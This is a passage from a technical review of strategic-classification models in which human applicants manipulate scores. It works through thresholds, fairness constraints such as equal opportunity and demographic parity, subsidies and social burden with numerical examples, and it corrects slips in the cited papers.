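Theorem 4.5 combines these movements with the shape of the manipulation curve. If a group's threshold is below its manipulation peak, or if the group has no peak, a lower threshold reduces manipulation and the decision maker should raise k₁. If the threshold is above the peak and the base rate is below one half, a higher threshold reduces manipulation and the decision maker should raise k₂. (To end up with less manipulation than under the non-anticipating threshold as well, manipulation at that threshold has to exceed the level it approaches when nobody passes.)

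With two groups there are four combinations.

| To reduce manipulation, the disadvantaged group needs | The advantaged group needs | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold | A lower threshold | Narrows if the disadvantaged group gains more |
| A higher threshold | A higher threshold | Narrows if the advantaged group loses more |
| A lower threshold | A higher threshold | Narrows, until the order of the groups reverses |
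| A higher threshold | A lower threshold | Widens |

When both thresholds have to move in the same direction, the outcome depends on how far each one moves, so the decision maker has to choose a separate weight for each group. If both thresholds should fall, it can raise k₁ slightly for the advantaged group and by more for the disadvantaged group, until the disadvantaged group catches up. If both should rise, it can raise k₂ by more for the advantaged group. Equal increases are not guaranteed to narrow the gap. A college using separate weights would value the same achievement, or the same failure, differently depending on the student's group, which may be harder to defend in public than a difference in thresholds.

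Theorem 4.6 covers three of the combinations, and Corollary 4.7 covers the one in which the disadvantaged group needs a higher threshold and the advantaged group a lower one. In that case, each threshold change that reduces manipulation also widens the gap, so the corollary does not guarantee that reducing manipulation is compatible with narrowing the gap.

The printed theorem contains a slip that reverses its third scenario. Group a is the advantaged group in the theorem's opening line, but the third scenario lowers group a's threshold and raises group b's, which would widen the gap. The proof makes the same adjustments but gives the reason that a is "already the disadvantaged group", and a is also the disadvantaged group in the corollary's proof and the numerical examples. The adjustments narrow the gap only if a is disadvantaged, and the table above uses that reading.

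Even on that reading, the combination can widen the gap. Xie and colleagues define the advantaged group by the non-anticipating thresholds, but the changes start from the anticipating ones, under which the order of the groups may be reversed. Suppose Group A has a base rate of 0.35, with q and ε both 0.2, and Group B has a base rate of 0.25, with q and ε both 0.5. A decision maker who ignores responses accepts 45 per cent of A's qualified members and 27 per cent of B's, so B is disadvantaged. A decision maker who anticipates responses accepts 10 per cent of A's and 95 per cent of B's. Lowering B's threshold and raising A's, the combination in the theorem, would then reduce manipulation further but widen the gap, because B is already far ahead.

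### Groups that differ only in their base rates

A low base rate is one of the conditions for the conflict. The disadvantaged group must need a higher threshold, and Xie and colleagues show that a larger k₂ is guaranteed to raise its threshold only if fewer than half of its members are qualified. The corollary's proof that unfairness gets worse refers to this condition.

The connection is closer when the groups have the same score distributions, costs, q and ε. The payoff from a group can then be written as

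U(θ) = uα[1 − F₁(θ)] + (1 − α)Y(θ)

where Y(θ) is the average payoff from people who start out unqualified and is the same function for both groups. A higher base rate puts more weight on 1 − F₁(θ), which is larger at lower thresholds. So the group with the higher base rate never has the higher anticipating threshold. Both groups also share one manipulation peak. If their thresholds lie on opposite sides of it, the disadvantaged group must be above the peak and the advantaged group below it, which is the combination where the aims conflict.

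The helpful mixed combination, in which the disadvantaged group needs a lower threshold and the advantaged group a higher one, cannot arise between such groups unless they also differ in some other way. For example, the college might catch more cheats in the disadvantaged group, or that group's members might succeed more often when they study. Either difference would move that group's peak up.

A small difference in base rates is enough to produce the conflict. Suppose the base rate is 0.40 in Group A and 0.35 in Group B, q and ε are both 0.2, and everything else is as in Xie and colleagues' examples. Payoffs are in units of u.

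| | Ignoring responses, A / B | Anticipating responses, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.91 / 1.12 | −0.13 / 2.31 |
| Share of unqualified people who manipulate | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.40 / 0.55 |
| Selection rate on original scores | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.68 / 0.04 |
| True-positive rate | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.10 |
| Payoff per head | 0.024 / −0.014 | 0.033 / 0.004 |

The true-positive gap grows from 0.09 to 0.78 and the selection-rate gap from 0.08 to 0.64. Theorem 5.4 showed a similar risk for groups on opposite sides of break-even, but here both groups are below it. With groups like these, the decision maker can reasonably either accept most people, which encourages study but lets in many who fail, or accept only a few with very high scores. The first policy is better for Group A, where slightly more members are qualified, and the second is better for Group B, so the best policy switches somewhere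 between the two base rates.

Manipulation peaks at a threshold of 1.33, so lowering A's threshold and raising B's would reduce it further. Raising A's threshold or lowering B's would narrow the gap but at first increase manipulation.

### How much weight is enough?

The proof of Corollary 4.7 assumes that the disadvantaged group will manipulate less only if k₂ rises. This is true of small changes, but a larger change can move the threshold past the point where manipulation peaks, so that manipulation falls again. In the example, raising k₁ for Group B by 36 per cent makes its threshold jump to about −0.9. The decision maker then accepts 97 per cent of B's qualified members instead of 10 per cent, and the share of unqualified members who manipulate drops from 55 to 27 per cent. Both aims are met in a case where they were supposed to conflict. However, the decision maker, who had made a small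 profit on Group B, now loses 0.05u per head.

If there is no limit on the weights, raising k₁ for both groups in any pair until the decision maker accepts everybody it hasn't caught cheating reduces manipulation to its lowest possible level and completely closes both gaps, measured on original scores. The "always" in the theorem and the lack of a guarantee in the corollary therefore rest on different standards. The proofs behind the theorem let weights grow towards accepting everyone or no one, but the same freedom would remove the conflict in the corollary. Unlimited weights also don't help in every case the theorem covers. If the disadvantaged group needs a lower threshold and the advantaged group a higher one, unlimited weights would lead the decision maker to accept everybody from the first group and nobody from the second.

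Xie and colleagues' numerical examples with normally distributed scores also end up close to these extremes. The next table shows their three pairs of groups, where A is the advantaged group in each pair. The column for qualified people accepted comes from recalculating each example.

| Base rates, A / B | q and ε | Policy | Share of unqualified people who manipulate, A / B | Qualified people accepted, A / B | True-positive gap | Payoff per head, A / B |
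|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.5 | Ignores responses | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.19 | 0.086 | 0.060 / 0.029 |
| | | Anticipates | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.019 | 0.251 / 0.204 |
| | | Anticipates, larger k₁ | 0.02 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 | 0.241 / 0.191 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.25 | Ignores responses | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.82 / 0.54 | 0.280 | 0.327 / 0.054 |
| | | Anticipates | 0.17 / 0.27 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.073 | 0.385 / 0.088 |
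| | | Anticipates, larger k₁ | 0.16 / 0.18 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.384 / 0.081 |
| 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.2 | Ignores responses | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.088 | −0.014 / −0.036 |
| | | Anticipates | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.004 / 0.001 |
| | | Anticipates, larger k₂ | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.002 | 0 / 0 |

(The table corrects some slips in the paper, which swaps the captions of the first two examples. For base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, it also swaps the payoffs of the two anticipating policies, so that the adjusted policy appears to earn more than the one that maximises earnings. For base rates of 0.35 and 0.30, it gives manipulation shares of 0.69 and 0.67 under the policy that ignores responses, where the stated parameters give 0.59 for both groups.)

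For base rates of 0.25 and 0.20, the adjusted policy closes the gap by accepting everyone it doesn't catch cheating. Nearly all of the unqualified people study and half of those who study succeed, so about 59 per cent of Group B ends up qualified, and the decision maker loses only a little of its payoff. But a college with this policy no longer uses the exam to select students, and the result depends on half of all attempts to improve succeeding even when every honest student is sure to get in.

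The example with base rates of 0.35 and 0.30 is much less attractive. The gap falls from 0.084 to 0.002, but the payoff is zero in both groups and the share of unqualified people who manipulate is at its limiting value of 0.5. Together, the payoff and this share imply that the decision maker accepts almost nobody, so the groups are equal in that both are almost entirely rejected. The decision maker accepted 45 and 36 per cent of the qualified members when it ignored responses, and anticipating responses cut these figures to 10 and 1 per cent before the weights changed.

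Xie and colleagues answer the worry about extremes by treating the weights as a regulariser, a term that steers an optimisation towards solutions with some desirable property without dominating it, so the weights should be moderate. In their examples with normal scores, they raise the weights to 1.25 times the original. In their credit-score calculations, a factor of 1.5 reduces both manipulation and the true-positive gap with little loss.

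A moderate weight can still produce an extreme threshold. With base rates of 0.25 and 0.20, raising k₁ to 1.25 times the original makes the decision maker accept practically everyone. With base rates of 0.35 and 0.30, recalculating the example with k₂ at 1.25 times the original gives thresholds of about 2.5 and 3.5 and a gap of about 0.06, a modest improvement on 0.084. Reaching the published gap of 0.002 would take a much larger weight. Xie and colleagues also check that the adjusted policy earns more than the policy that ignores responses. This is a weak safeguard when the policy that ignores responses loses money, because even rejecting every applicant would pass.

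### Catching more cheats

Xie and colleagues treat ε as fixed, but a decision maker can usually change it. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let a firm choose how often to check each feature that people could fake and how heavily to punish those it catches. In their model, a person's behaviour depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by what the person loses if caught. In Xie and colleagues' model, people caught cheating lose only the chance of acceptance, so the college can change that product only by changing the probability of detection.

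More detection can remove the conflict between the groups with base rates of 0.40 and 0.35, without special weights for either group. If ε rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for both, with q still at 0.2, the peak moves up from 1.33 to 2.71. The anticipating thresholds become 0.36 for A and 0.65 for B, so both groups are below the peak. The decision maker accepts 74 per cent of A's qualified members, down from 87 per cent, and 64 per cent of B's, which narrows the gap from 0.78 to 0.10. Manipulation falls to 19 per cent of the unqualified in A and 26 per cent in B, and the payoff rises in both groups.

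These figures leave out the cost of the checks and any harm to honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti include both and find that welfare rises with the intensity of auditing only up to the level that just deters gaming. Beyond that, more checks mainly add false accusations. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more detection and milder penalties. The checks can also be hard to design. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that determining whether any audit policy would make people report truthfully can be computationally intractable, even with only two people, though some cases are easier when acceptance depends on a threshold.

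### What the decision maker would have to know

To choose weights sensibly, the decision maker needs to know each group's q, ε, base rate, three score distributions and distribution of C_M − C_I. Xie and colleagues propose a procedure for estimating these quantities from population data, but they concede that accurate estimation is still difficult because controlled experiments are expensive. In their credit-score calculations, moderate random errors in q or ε weaken the benefits without reversing them.

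Some of these quantities are hard to observe. A college knows how many cheats it caught, but ε also depends on how many it missed, so it would have to audit a sample of students much more thoroughly than usual. To estimate q, it has to know who tried to improve and which of them became qualified, including people it would normally reject. The share who manipulate at one threshold gives only one point on the distribution of cost differences. To estimate the rest, the college would have to try several thresholds on comparable applicants, including some far from the one it wants to use.

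Errors in the base rate could also be more damaging than errors in q or ε. In the example with base rates of 0.40 and 0.35, a mistake of five percentage points would change the share of a group's qualified members who are accepted from 87 per cent to 10 per cent. Lenders, at least, don't normally observe the base rate among applicants. As Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, a lender sees whether accepted applicants repay but never learns whether rejected applicants would have. A scoring model tested only on accepted applicants therefore looks more accurate than it is.

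The remedy is to lend to some applicants without looking at their scores. This is costly, and Kozodoi and colleagues know of very few studies with such data. One sample, described in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), comes from the German lender Kreditech. It contains 1,967 customers who received loans without scoring, and they defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of customers accepted in the usual way. A sample like this would give a much better estimate of the base rate if it were large enough to divide by group. But the lender could not tell from repayment records alone which borrowers had faked their applications, or which had tried to improve their finances and failed.

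## What requiring equal rates does to manipulation

So far the decision maker has chosen its thresholds freely, and the gap between the groups has been a side effect. A regulator could instead require equal rates. Would a fairness constraint that closes the gap also reduce manipulation? Zhang and colleagues study a decision maker who anticipates manipulation and must satisfy either demographic parity or equal opportunity, measured on original scores. They find that the constraint can reduce manipulation in both groups, in one or in neither. In the running example, it increases manipulation in both.

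### Towards the peak or away from it

Under a fairness constraint, each threshold for Group A allows only one for Group B. If the payoff from each group has a single maximum, the constraint always raises one threshold and lowers the other. If both thresholds were higher than the decision maker would freely choose, lowering both slightly would keep the rates equal and increase the payoff from each group. The same argument rules out both being too low. The advantaged group's threshold therefore rises and the disadvantaged group's falls. The smaller group's threshold usually moves more, because moving it reduces the total payoff less.

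The effect on manipulation depends on where each threshold starts. Every threshold has a mirror point on the other side of the manipulation peak, where an impostor gains the same amount. In the running example, the threshold and its mirror point are equally far from the peak. Moving a threshold towards the peak increases manipulation, unless the threshold ends up past its mirror point.

When the disadvantaged group is below break-even and the advantaged group is above it, the constraint pushes both thresholds towards the peak. The table shows the result for two groups of equal size, with base rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and costs uniform on [0, 1].

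| | No constraint, A / B | Equal opportunity, A / B | Demographic parity, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.68 / 2.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.38 / −0.04 |
| Share of unqualified people who manipulate | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.33 |
| Selection rate on original scores | 0.89 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.62 / 0.62 |
| True-positive rate | 0.95 / 0.16 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.85 |
| Payoff per head | 0.430 / 0.019 | 0.347 / −0.111 | 0.363 / −0.185 |

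Equal opportunity puts both groups exactly at the peak, where impostors are deterred least. But requiring equal rates also undoes most of the harm that anticipating manipulation did to Group B. Of the 300 qualified people per 1,000 members of Group B, the decision maker accepts 207 under equal opportunity and 255 under demographic parity, compared with 47 without either constraint. However, manipulation increases, and the decision maker takes a loss on Group B.

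Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, which means a common threshold if qualified people's scores have the same distribution in both groups. If the other distributions also match, the decision maker's total payoff is the same as it would be from a single group whose base rate is the two groups' average, weighted by size. Here that average is 0.5, the break-even rate, so the best threshold is at the peak.

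### One group manipulates more and the other less

Theorem 6.3 describes two situations in which the constraint has opposite effects on the groups, provided each group's payoff has a single maximum.

In one case, both groups are on the same side of break-even and one has a sufficiently extreme base rate. For example, with base rates of 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B, and equal costs and group sizes, the free thresholds are 1.51 and 2.01, both above the peak. Equal opportunity replaces both with 1.78. Group A's threshold moves away from the peak, so the share of its unqualified members who manipulate falls from 24 to 18 per cent. Group B's threshold moves towards the peak, so its share rises from 13 to 18 per cent. When both groups are above break-even, the roles are usually reversed and the advantaged group manipulates more. The base rate must be extreme so that the group's threshold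 starts too far from the peak for the constraint to move it past its mirror point.

In the other situation, the groups are on opposite sides of break-even, and the group above it is both highly qualified and a large part of the population. Suppose 90 per cent of applicants belong to Group A, which has a base rate of 0.9, and Group B's base rate is still 0.3. The average base rate is 0.84, so equal opportunity gives a common threshold of −1.31. Group A's threshold rises from −1.76, and its manipulation rate increases from 4 to 8 per cent. Group B's threshold falls from 2.01, past the point where manipulation peaks and past −1.01, where manipulation would be the same as at 2.01. Its manipulation rate therefore drops from 13 to 8 per cent.

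The decision maker accepts 93 per cent of Group B's members on their original scores and loses an average of 0.34 on each member. It tolerates this loss only because the group is small. If the groups were equally large, the common threshold would be −0.28 and 29 per cent of unqualified people in each would manipulate. The same constraint on the same two groups can therefore reduce or increase manipulation in Group B, depending on how many people from each group apply.

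Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, summarise this line of work as showing that fairness interventions can have unequal effects on groups' incentives to manipulate. Because these models hold base rates fixed, requiring equal rates does not remove the difference in base rates that made the requirement necessary.

The effect is more predictable when people start from their own scores. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, when a constraint raises the advantaged group's threshold and lowers the disadvantaged group's, unqualified members of the advantaged group manipulate less and those of the disadvantaged group manipulate more. This result, their Corollary 9, holds whichever side of break-even each group is on, but it assumes the many conditions of their Proposition 8.

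### Both groups manipulate less

Theorem 6.4 gives conditions under which the constraint discourages manipulation in both groups. Both groups must be on the same side of break-even, and each payoff must again have a single maximum. One group must also be close to break-even and make up most of the population.

Suppose both groups are above break-even, so both thresholds start below their peaks. Suppose also that the large group is close to break-even, so its threshold is just below its peak. If the large group is disadvantaged, the constraint lowers its threshold a little, away from the peak, and manipulation in that group falls. The smaller group's threshold has to rise until the rates match. Manipulation in that group also falls if its threshold rises past its mirror point, which the theorem's remaining condition ensures.

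Proposition D.2 shows that this can happen when the test separates qualified from unqualified people less well in the larger group. It assumes normally distributed scores with equal variances. For equal opportunity, the smaller group's base rate must also be close enough to break-even. For demographic parity, both groups' base rates must be close to break-even. They must be above it if a wrong acceptance loses more than a right one gains, and below it if a wrong acceptance loses less.

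In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, unqualified and qualified people score −2 and 2 on average in the large group and −5 and 5 in the small one, with a standard deviation of 4.5 in every case. Both groups' peaks are at zero. A wrong acceptance loses twice what a right one gains, so accepting someone breaks even when they have a two-thirds chance of being qualified. With its threshold at the peak, the large group has a true-positive rate of 67 per cent. The small group's threshold has to rise to 3 to match this. If the small group's base rate is between two thirds and about 0.89, its threshold starts between −3 and 0, so the rise takes it past the mirror point of where it started.

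This hurts the small group. More than 87 per cent of its qualified members used to be accepted, and now only about 67 per cent are. The example confirms the direction of the effect, but the reduction in manipulation in the large group is too small to matter much because there was almost none to prevent. Zhang and colleagues use a beta distribution in which an impostor costs most people nearly the full value of acceptance. Even when manipulation in the large group is at its peak, only about 2 in 100,000 unqualified people would hire one.

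### Equal opportunity and demographic parity

Theorems 6.2 to 6.4 apply to both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but the two constraints differ in the case covered by Proposition D.3. When two groups have the same score distributions but base rates on opposite sides of break-even, demographic parity can reduce manipulation in both groups, whereas equal opportunity never does.

Manipulation peaks at the same threshold in both groups, and A's threshold starts below that peak while B's starts above it. Equal opportunity requires a common threshold. If it lies between the two starting thresholds, it reduces manipulation in both groups only if it is above A's mirror point (the threshold across the peak with the same manipulation as A's start) and below B's. No threshold meets both conditions, because A's mirror point is above the peak and B's is below it. A very low or very high common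 threshold could deter impostors in both groups, but the decision maker would earn more from each group by raising the low one or lowering the high one.

Demographic parity can reverse the order of the two thresholds. Because a smaller share of Group B is qualified, its threshold must be below A's for the selection rates to match. The thresholds may have to move far if the test separates qualified from unqualified people well, because the share accepted from each group is then close to its base rate. The decision maker can equalise those shares only by rejecting many qualified people from A or accepting many unqualified people from B.

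Suppose qualified people have a mean score of 4 instead of 1, which puts the peak at 2. The base rates are 0.55 and 0.30, and the groups are the same size. Costs are uniform on [0, 5], so at least four fifths of people would never pay for an impostor.

| | No constraint, A / B | Equal opportunity, A / B | Demographic parity, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.92 / 2.58 | 2.14 / 2.14 | 2.95 / 0.70 |
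| Share of unqualified people who manipulate | 0.191 / 0.183 | 0.190 / 0.190 | 0.171 / 0.151 |

Under demographic parity, both thresholds pass their mirror points and manipulation falls in both groups. Under equal opportunity, manipulation barely changes in A and rises in B. In the earlier example with a weaker test, demographic parity moved the thresholds less. A's threshold stayed below the peak, and B's crossed the peak but did not reach its mirror point.

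But the reduction in manipulation is a poor argument for demographic parity. Fewer people hire impostors because the thresholds have made the test less useful. The decision maker now rejects 15 per cent of Group A's qualified members, up from 2 per cent, and would accept 24 per cent of Group B's unqualified members on their honest scores, up from about half a per cent. Someone who supports demographic parity for other reasons can still count the reduction as a benefit.

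The conditions are also narrower than those in the proof, which requires only that Group A be sufficiently large for demographic parity to discourage manipulation in both groups. A has to be large enough to pull B's threshold past its mirror point, but not so large that its own threshold barely moves. If A makes up nearly the whole population, its threshold rises only slightly from its starting point below the peak, and that small increase encourages manipulation.

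### When both thresholds move the same way

All of these results except Proposition D.3 rely on each group's payoff having a single maximum. When manipulation is easy, a payoff can have one local maximum at a strict threshold and another at a lax one. The argument that the thresholds must move in opposite directions then fails, because moving a threshold slightly back towards the group's best one may reduce the payoff.

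Theorem 6.2 covers constraints that raise both thresholds or lower both. If the groups are on opposite sides of break-even, one manipulates more and the other less. If they are on the same side, both may manipulate more. Zhang and colleagues illustrate these possibilities with two examples in Appendix C, both using equal opportunity and equal weights for the two kinds of error.

In the first example, one group has a base rate of 0.4 and makes up 30 per cent of the population, and the other has a base rate of 0.6. Qualified people score 5 on average and unqualified people −5. The constraint lowers both thresholds. In the group with the lower base rate, the threshold falls from well above the peak to well below it, and manipulation rises from 7.1 to 16.3 per cent. In the other group, the threshold was already lax and falls slightly, which reduces manipulation from 8.3 to 4.4 per cent. This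 second threshold falls because a lax threshold has to be lower in the first group to deter impostors, since a larger share of that group is unqualified.

In the second example, two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.65 and 0.60. Qualified people again score 5 on average in both groups, but unqualified people average −10 in the first group and −5 in the second. The constraint raises both thresholds, and manipulation increases from 12.6 to 30.2 per cent in the first group and from 10.5 to 13.6 per cent in the second.

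These percentages imply free thresholds of about −9 and −3.5 and a common threshold of about 3.3. The decision maker would do best to treat each group leniently, but no single lenient threshold suits both. At −3.5, nearly every unqualified person in the first group would hire an impostor. At −9, the decision maker would accept almost everyone in the second group. It therefore switches to a strict threshold for both.

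The free thresholds already accepted nearly all qualified people in the first group and 99.8 per cent in the second. To remove this gap of about 0.2 percentage points, the decision maker rejects about 28 per cent of qualified people in each group, and manipulation rises. A constraint that allowed a gap of one percentage point would have left the thresholds unchanged. The example therefore shows the danger of demanding exact equality when manipulation is easy, more than it provides evidence against equal opportunity itself.

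### A constraint that raises profits

Theorem 6.1 shows that if impostors are common enough, a binding constraint can increase the actual payoff from both groups for a decision maker that ignores manipulation, even though that decision maker expects any such constraint to lower its payoff. The increase occurs because the constraint moves the thresholds in a direction that a decision maker that anticipates manipulation might have chosen.

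In the simplest case, which is unusual, the disadvantaged group is above break-even and the advantaged group is below it. The constraint then lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold, which is already below its peak, and raises the advantaged group's, which is already above its peak. Both changes deter impostors. The theorem requires impostors to remain a serious enough problem at the new thresholds that the decision maker would still gain by moving each threshold further in the same direction.

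The earlier example in which only Group B's qualified members have a mean score of 4 is such a case under equal opportunity, because B has the higher true-positive rate despite its lower base rate. If the groups are equal in size and have base rates of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, equal opportunity lowers A's threshold from −0.35 to −0.57 and raises B's from 2.21 to 2.43. With costs uniform on [0, 1], the payoff per person rises from 0.424 to 0.429 in A and from −0.352 to −0.334 in B. Manipulation in A is too rare to meet the theorem's condition, but that condition is sufficient, not necessary. The gains are small, and the decision maker would still do better to reject everyone in Group B.

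The theorem also covers two groups on the same side of break-even if one of them is very close to it. If both groups are above break-even, the close one must be the advantaged group, whose threshold starts just below its peak. The constraint raises that threshold to the other side of the peak, where the payoff can be higher, and moves the disadvantaged group's threshold further down. If both groups are below break-even, the close one must be the disadvantaged group, and the constraint lowers its threshold past its peak.

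In the more common case, where the disadvantaged group is below break-even and the advantaged group is above it, a constraint moves both thresholds in the wrong direction for deterring impostors. With the original score distributions and base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, a non-anticipating decision maker bound by equal opportunity also chooses a common threshold of 0.5. Its payoff per person falls from 0.424 to 0.347 in Group A, and its loss in Group B grows from 0.006 to 0.111.

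## Models with one shared threshold, unequal costs or hidden thresholds

The models so far give each group its own published threshold, and in most of them an impostor charges the same fee whatever the client's own score. But many decision makers have to use one threshold for everybody, partly for legal reasons, and padding a score usually costs more the further it has to rise. In models with these features, the cost of manipulation matters more and base rates matter less.

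### One threshold and unequal costs

Hu and colleagues assume that people's true scores, before any gaming, show exactly who is qualified, and that members of the advantaged group, A, can raise their scores more easily than members of Group B. Suppose that everyone with a true score of 50 or more is qualified. Members of A are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points, and members of B by up to 4. A threshold of 60 admits exactly the qualified members of Group A, because people with a true score of 50 can just reach it. The equivalent threshold for Group B is 54. At a shared threshold of 57, members of A need a true score of at least 47 to get in, and members of B need at least 53.

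Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whatever weights the decision maker puts on the two kinds of error. The best shared threshold wrongly accepts only members of A and wrongly rejects only members of B. The result also holds for several features if costs are linear. People then put their effort into whichever feature raises the score most per unit of cost.

Gaps measured on original scores would not show this harm, because two groups with the same scores have the same share of members above 57. The gaps here therefore count successful manipulators as accepted. Suppose scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A decision maker who ignores manipulation sets a threshold of 50 and accepts 60 per cent of A and 54 per cent of B, including every qualified person. One who anticipates manipulation raises the threshold to 57 and accepts 53 and 47 per cent. The selection-rate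 gap is still 6 percentage points, but there is now also a true-positive gap, because 6 per cent of B's qualified members are rejected and none of A's are.

Separate thresholds of 60 and 54 would close both gaps. In the impostor model, separate thresholds widened the gap between groups because the decision maker used base rates to interpret an ambiguous score. Here, base rates add no information beyond the score. Easy manipulation in Group A raised only A's threshold in Theorem 5.5, but with a shared threshold it raises the threshold for B as well.

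Who suffers from the mistakes depends partly on how costs rise. Hu and colleagues analyze the case where the groups are the same size, scores are spread evenly, both kinds of error count equally and A's costs are a fixed fraction of B's. If each extra point costs more than the last, the decision maker chooses the threshold that produces no errors in A, so the only mistakes are rejections of qualified members of B. If each extra point costs less than the last, the decision maker chooses the threshold that produces no errors in B, and the only mistakes are acceptances of unqualified members of A. With a constant cost per point, as in the example, all thresholds from 54 to 60 are equally good for the decision maker.

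### A subsidy that helps neither group

One possible remedy is to pay part of Group B's costs, for instance by funding test preparation. Hu and colleagues find that a subsidy can reduce the decision maker's mistakes, but that in some cases it benefits only the decision maker.

This can happen with the same numbers. Suppose the decision maker minds rejecting a qualified person more than accepting an unqualified one, so it starts with a threshold of 54. It then pays half of B's costs, which lets members of B add 8 points instead of 4. The decision maker can now raise the threshold to 58 without rejecting any qualified member of B.

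Group B gets no extra places, since everyone with a true score of 50 or more was already getting in. But the total cost of manipulating rises for most of its manipulators. Someone with a true score of 52 used to need 2 extra points, each costing a quarter of the value of acceptance, and now needs 6, each costing an eighth, so the total rises from half the value of acceptance to three quarters. People with true scores between 54 and 58 now have to manipulate too, though they didn't before. In Group A, people with true scores between 44 and 48 lose their places, and those between 48 and 58 have higher costs.

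The selection-rate gap meanwhile shrinks from 6 percentage points to 2, and fewer unqualified people get accepted by manipulating. The subsidy succeeds by both of the usual tests, although no applicant in either group is better off. The decision maker gains as long as the subsidy costs less than the wrong acceptances it prevents would have. Hu and colleagues add that in many such cases everyone, including the decision maker, would prefer that nobody could manipulate.

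### Unequal costs as a harm in themselves

The subsidy example shows that applicants can be worse off even when acceptance rates look fairer. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures this harm as "social burden", the average cost people must incur to be accepted. According to Hu and colleagues, the paper shows that an institution has to trade accuracy against social burden, and that strict thresholds burden the disadvantaged group more.

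If every point costs the same, a group's burden is its average shortfall below the threshold. Raising the threshold by a small amount adds that amount to the shortfall of everyone already below it, so the average rises faster in the group with more people below it. In the running example with base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, a shared threshold of 0.5 gives average shortfalls of 0.35 in Group A and 0.55 in Group B. Raising the threshold to 1.5 increases them to 0.95 and 1.28, so the difference grows from 0.20 to 0.33. Qualified members have the same average shortfall in both groups because their scores have the same distribution. Their shortfalls or burdens would differ if Group B's qualified members had lower scores or higher costs per point.

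*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that equal selection rates do not necessarily equalise these costs, which depend on how far unsuccessful applicants are from the threshold. Suppose a decision maker accepts the top half of each of two groups, whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The selection rates are equal, but unsuccessful applicants fall short by an average of 0.8 in the first group and 1.6 in the second.

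Keswani and Celis therefore train a classifier to minimise prediction loss subject to a limit on the difference in burden between groups. They replace the exact difference with an upper bound calculated from the thresholds, the share of each group below its threshold, the average score of those people and the steepness of the cost function. The institution needs a reasonable idea of how steeply costs rise, but not each person's costs.

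An experiment on American credit scores covered every pair of thresholds from 1 to 100 for Black and White borrowers, with a constant cost per point. Every shared threshold put at least as large a burden on Black borrowers as on White ones. Among pairs with nearly equal selection rates, the difference in burden ranged from 12 points in Black borrowers' favour to 30 points against them. The constraint brought the difference to about zero and reduced accuracy from 0.88 to 0.86.

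They also used survey records of about 251,000 Californians to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Here they assumed that the cost of changing the same feature is twice as high for Black people as for White people. Each difference in the table is the figure for Black people minus the figure for White people.

| Rule | Difference in selection rate | Difference in burden |
|---|---|---|
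| No constraint | −0.11 | 2.23 |
| Equal selection rates | 0.01 | 1.12 |
| Equal burdens | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Equalising selection rates halves the difference in burden. Equalising burdens opens a selection-rate gap of 24 percentage points in the other direction, more than twice the original gap. Accuracy falls only from 0.84 to 0.82. The result depends on the assumed doubling of costs. The burden measure also counts the full distance to acceptance for every unsuccessful person, including people who would never find that distance worth covering.

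Keswani and Celis also do not aim to discourage manipulation, which they see as a way for people to get round a bad decision. Their example is Black activists who reword posts that moderation software has wrongly flagged. They acknowledge that making manipulation easier may increase gaming, so an institution that adopts their constraint may have to accept more of it.

### How a fairer rule can become less fair

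Estornell and colleagues assume that everyone faces the same costs and the same threshold. They compare the most accurate rule with one that gives up some accuracy to reduce the gap between groups. Once people manipulate, the second rule can have the larger gap, a result they call fairness reversal.

Manipulation acts like a lower threshold. If people can add up to 1 point to their scores, a threshold of 1.5 admits those whose original scores are at least 0.5. The gap after manipulation at a threshold of 1.5 is the same as the gap before manipulation at 0.5, so a single curve of the gap before manipulation at each threshold also gives the gap after manipulation.

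This curve is zero at both ends, where everyone gets in or nobody does. Estornell and colleagues give conditions under which it has one peak. For selection rates, the peak is at the threshold where the two groups' score densities are equal. When the threshold is above the peak, lowering it slightly widens the gap, because this lets in a larger share of the advantaged group than of the disadvantaged one, while below the peak it narrows the gap.

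Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 1 in the advantaged group and 0 in the disadvantaged group. The peak is then at 0.5. Suppose also that the ordinary threshold is 1 and the fairness-constrained threshold is 1.5.

| Points people can add | Gap under the ordinary rule | Gap under the constrained rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
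| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

As people's ability to manipulate grows, both effective thresholds fall towards the peak. The ordinary threshold reaches it first, and its gap starts shrinking while the other gap is still growing. The order of the two gaps reverses once people can add more than 0.75 points. If people could add enough for everyone to get in, both gaps would vanish.

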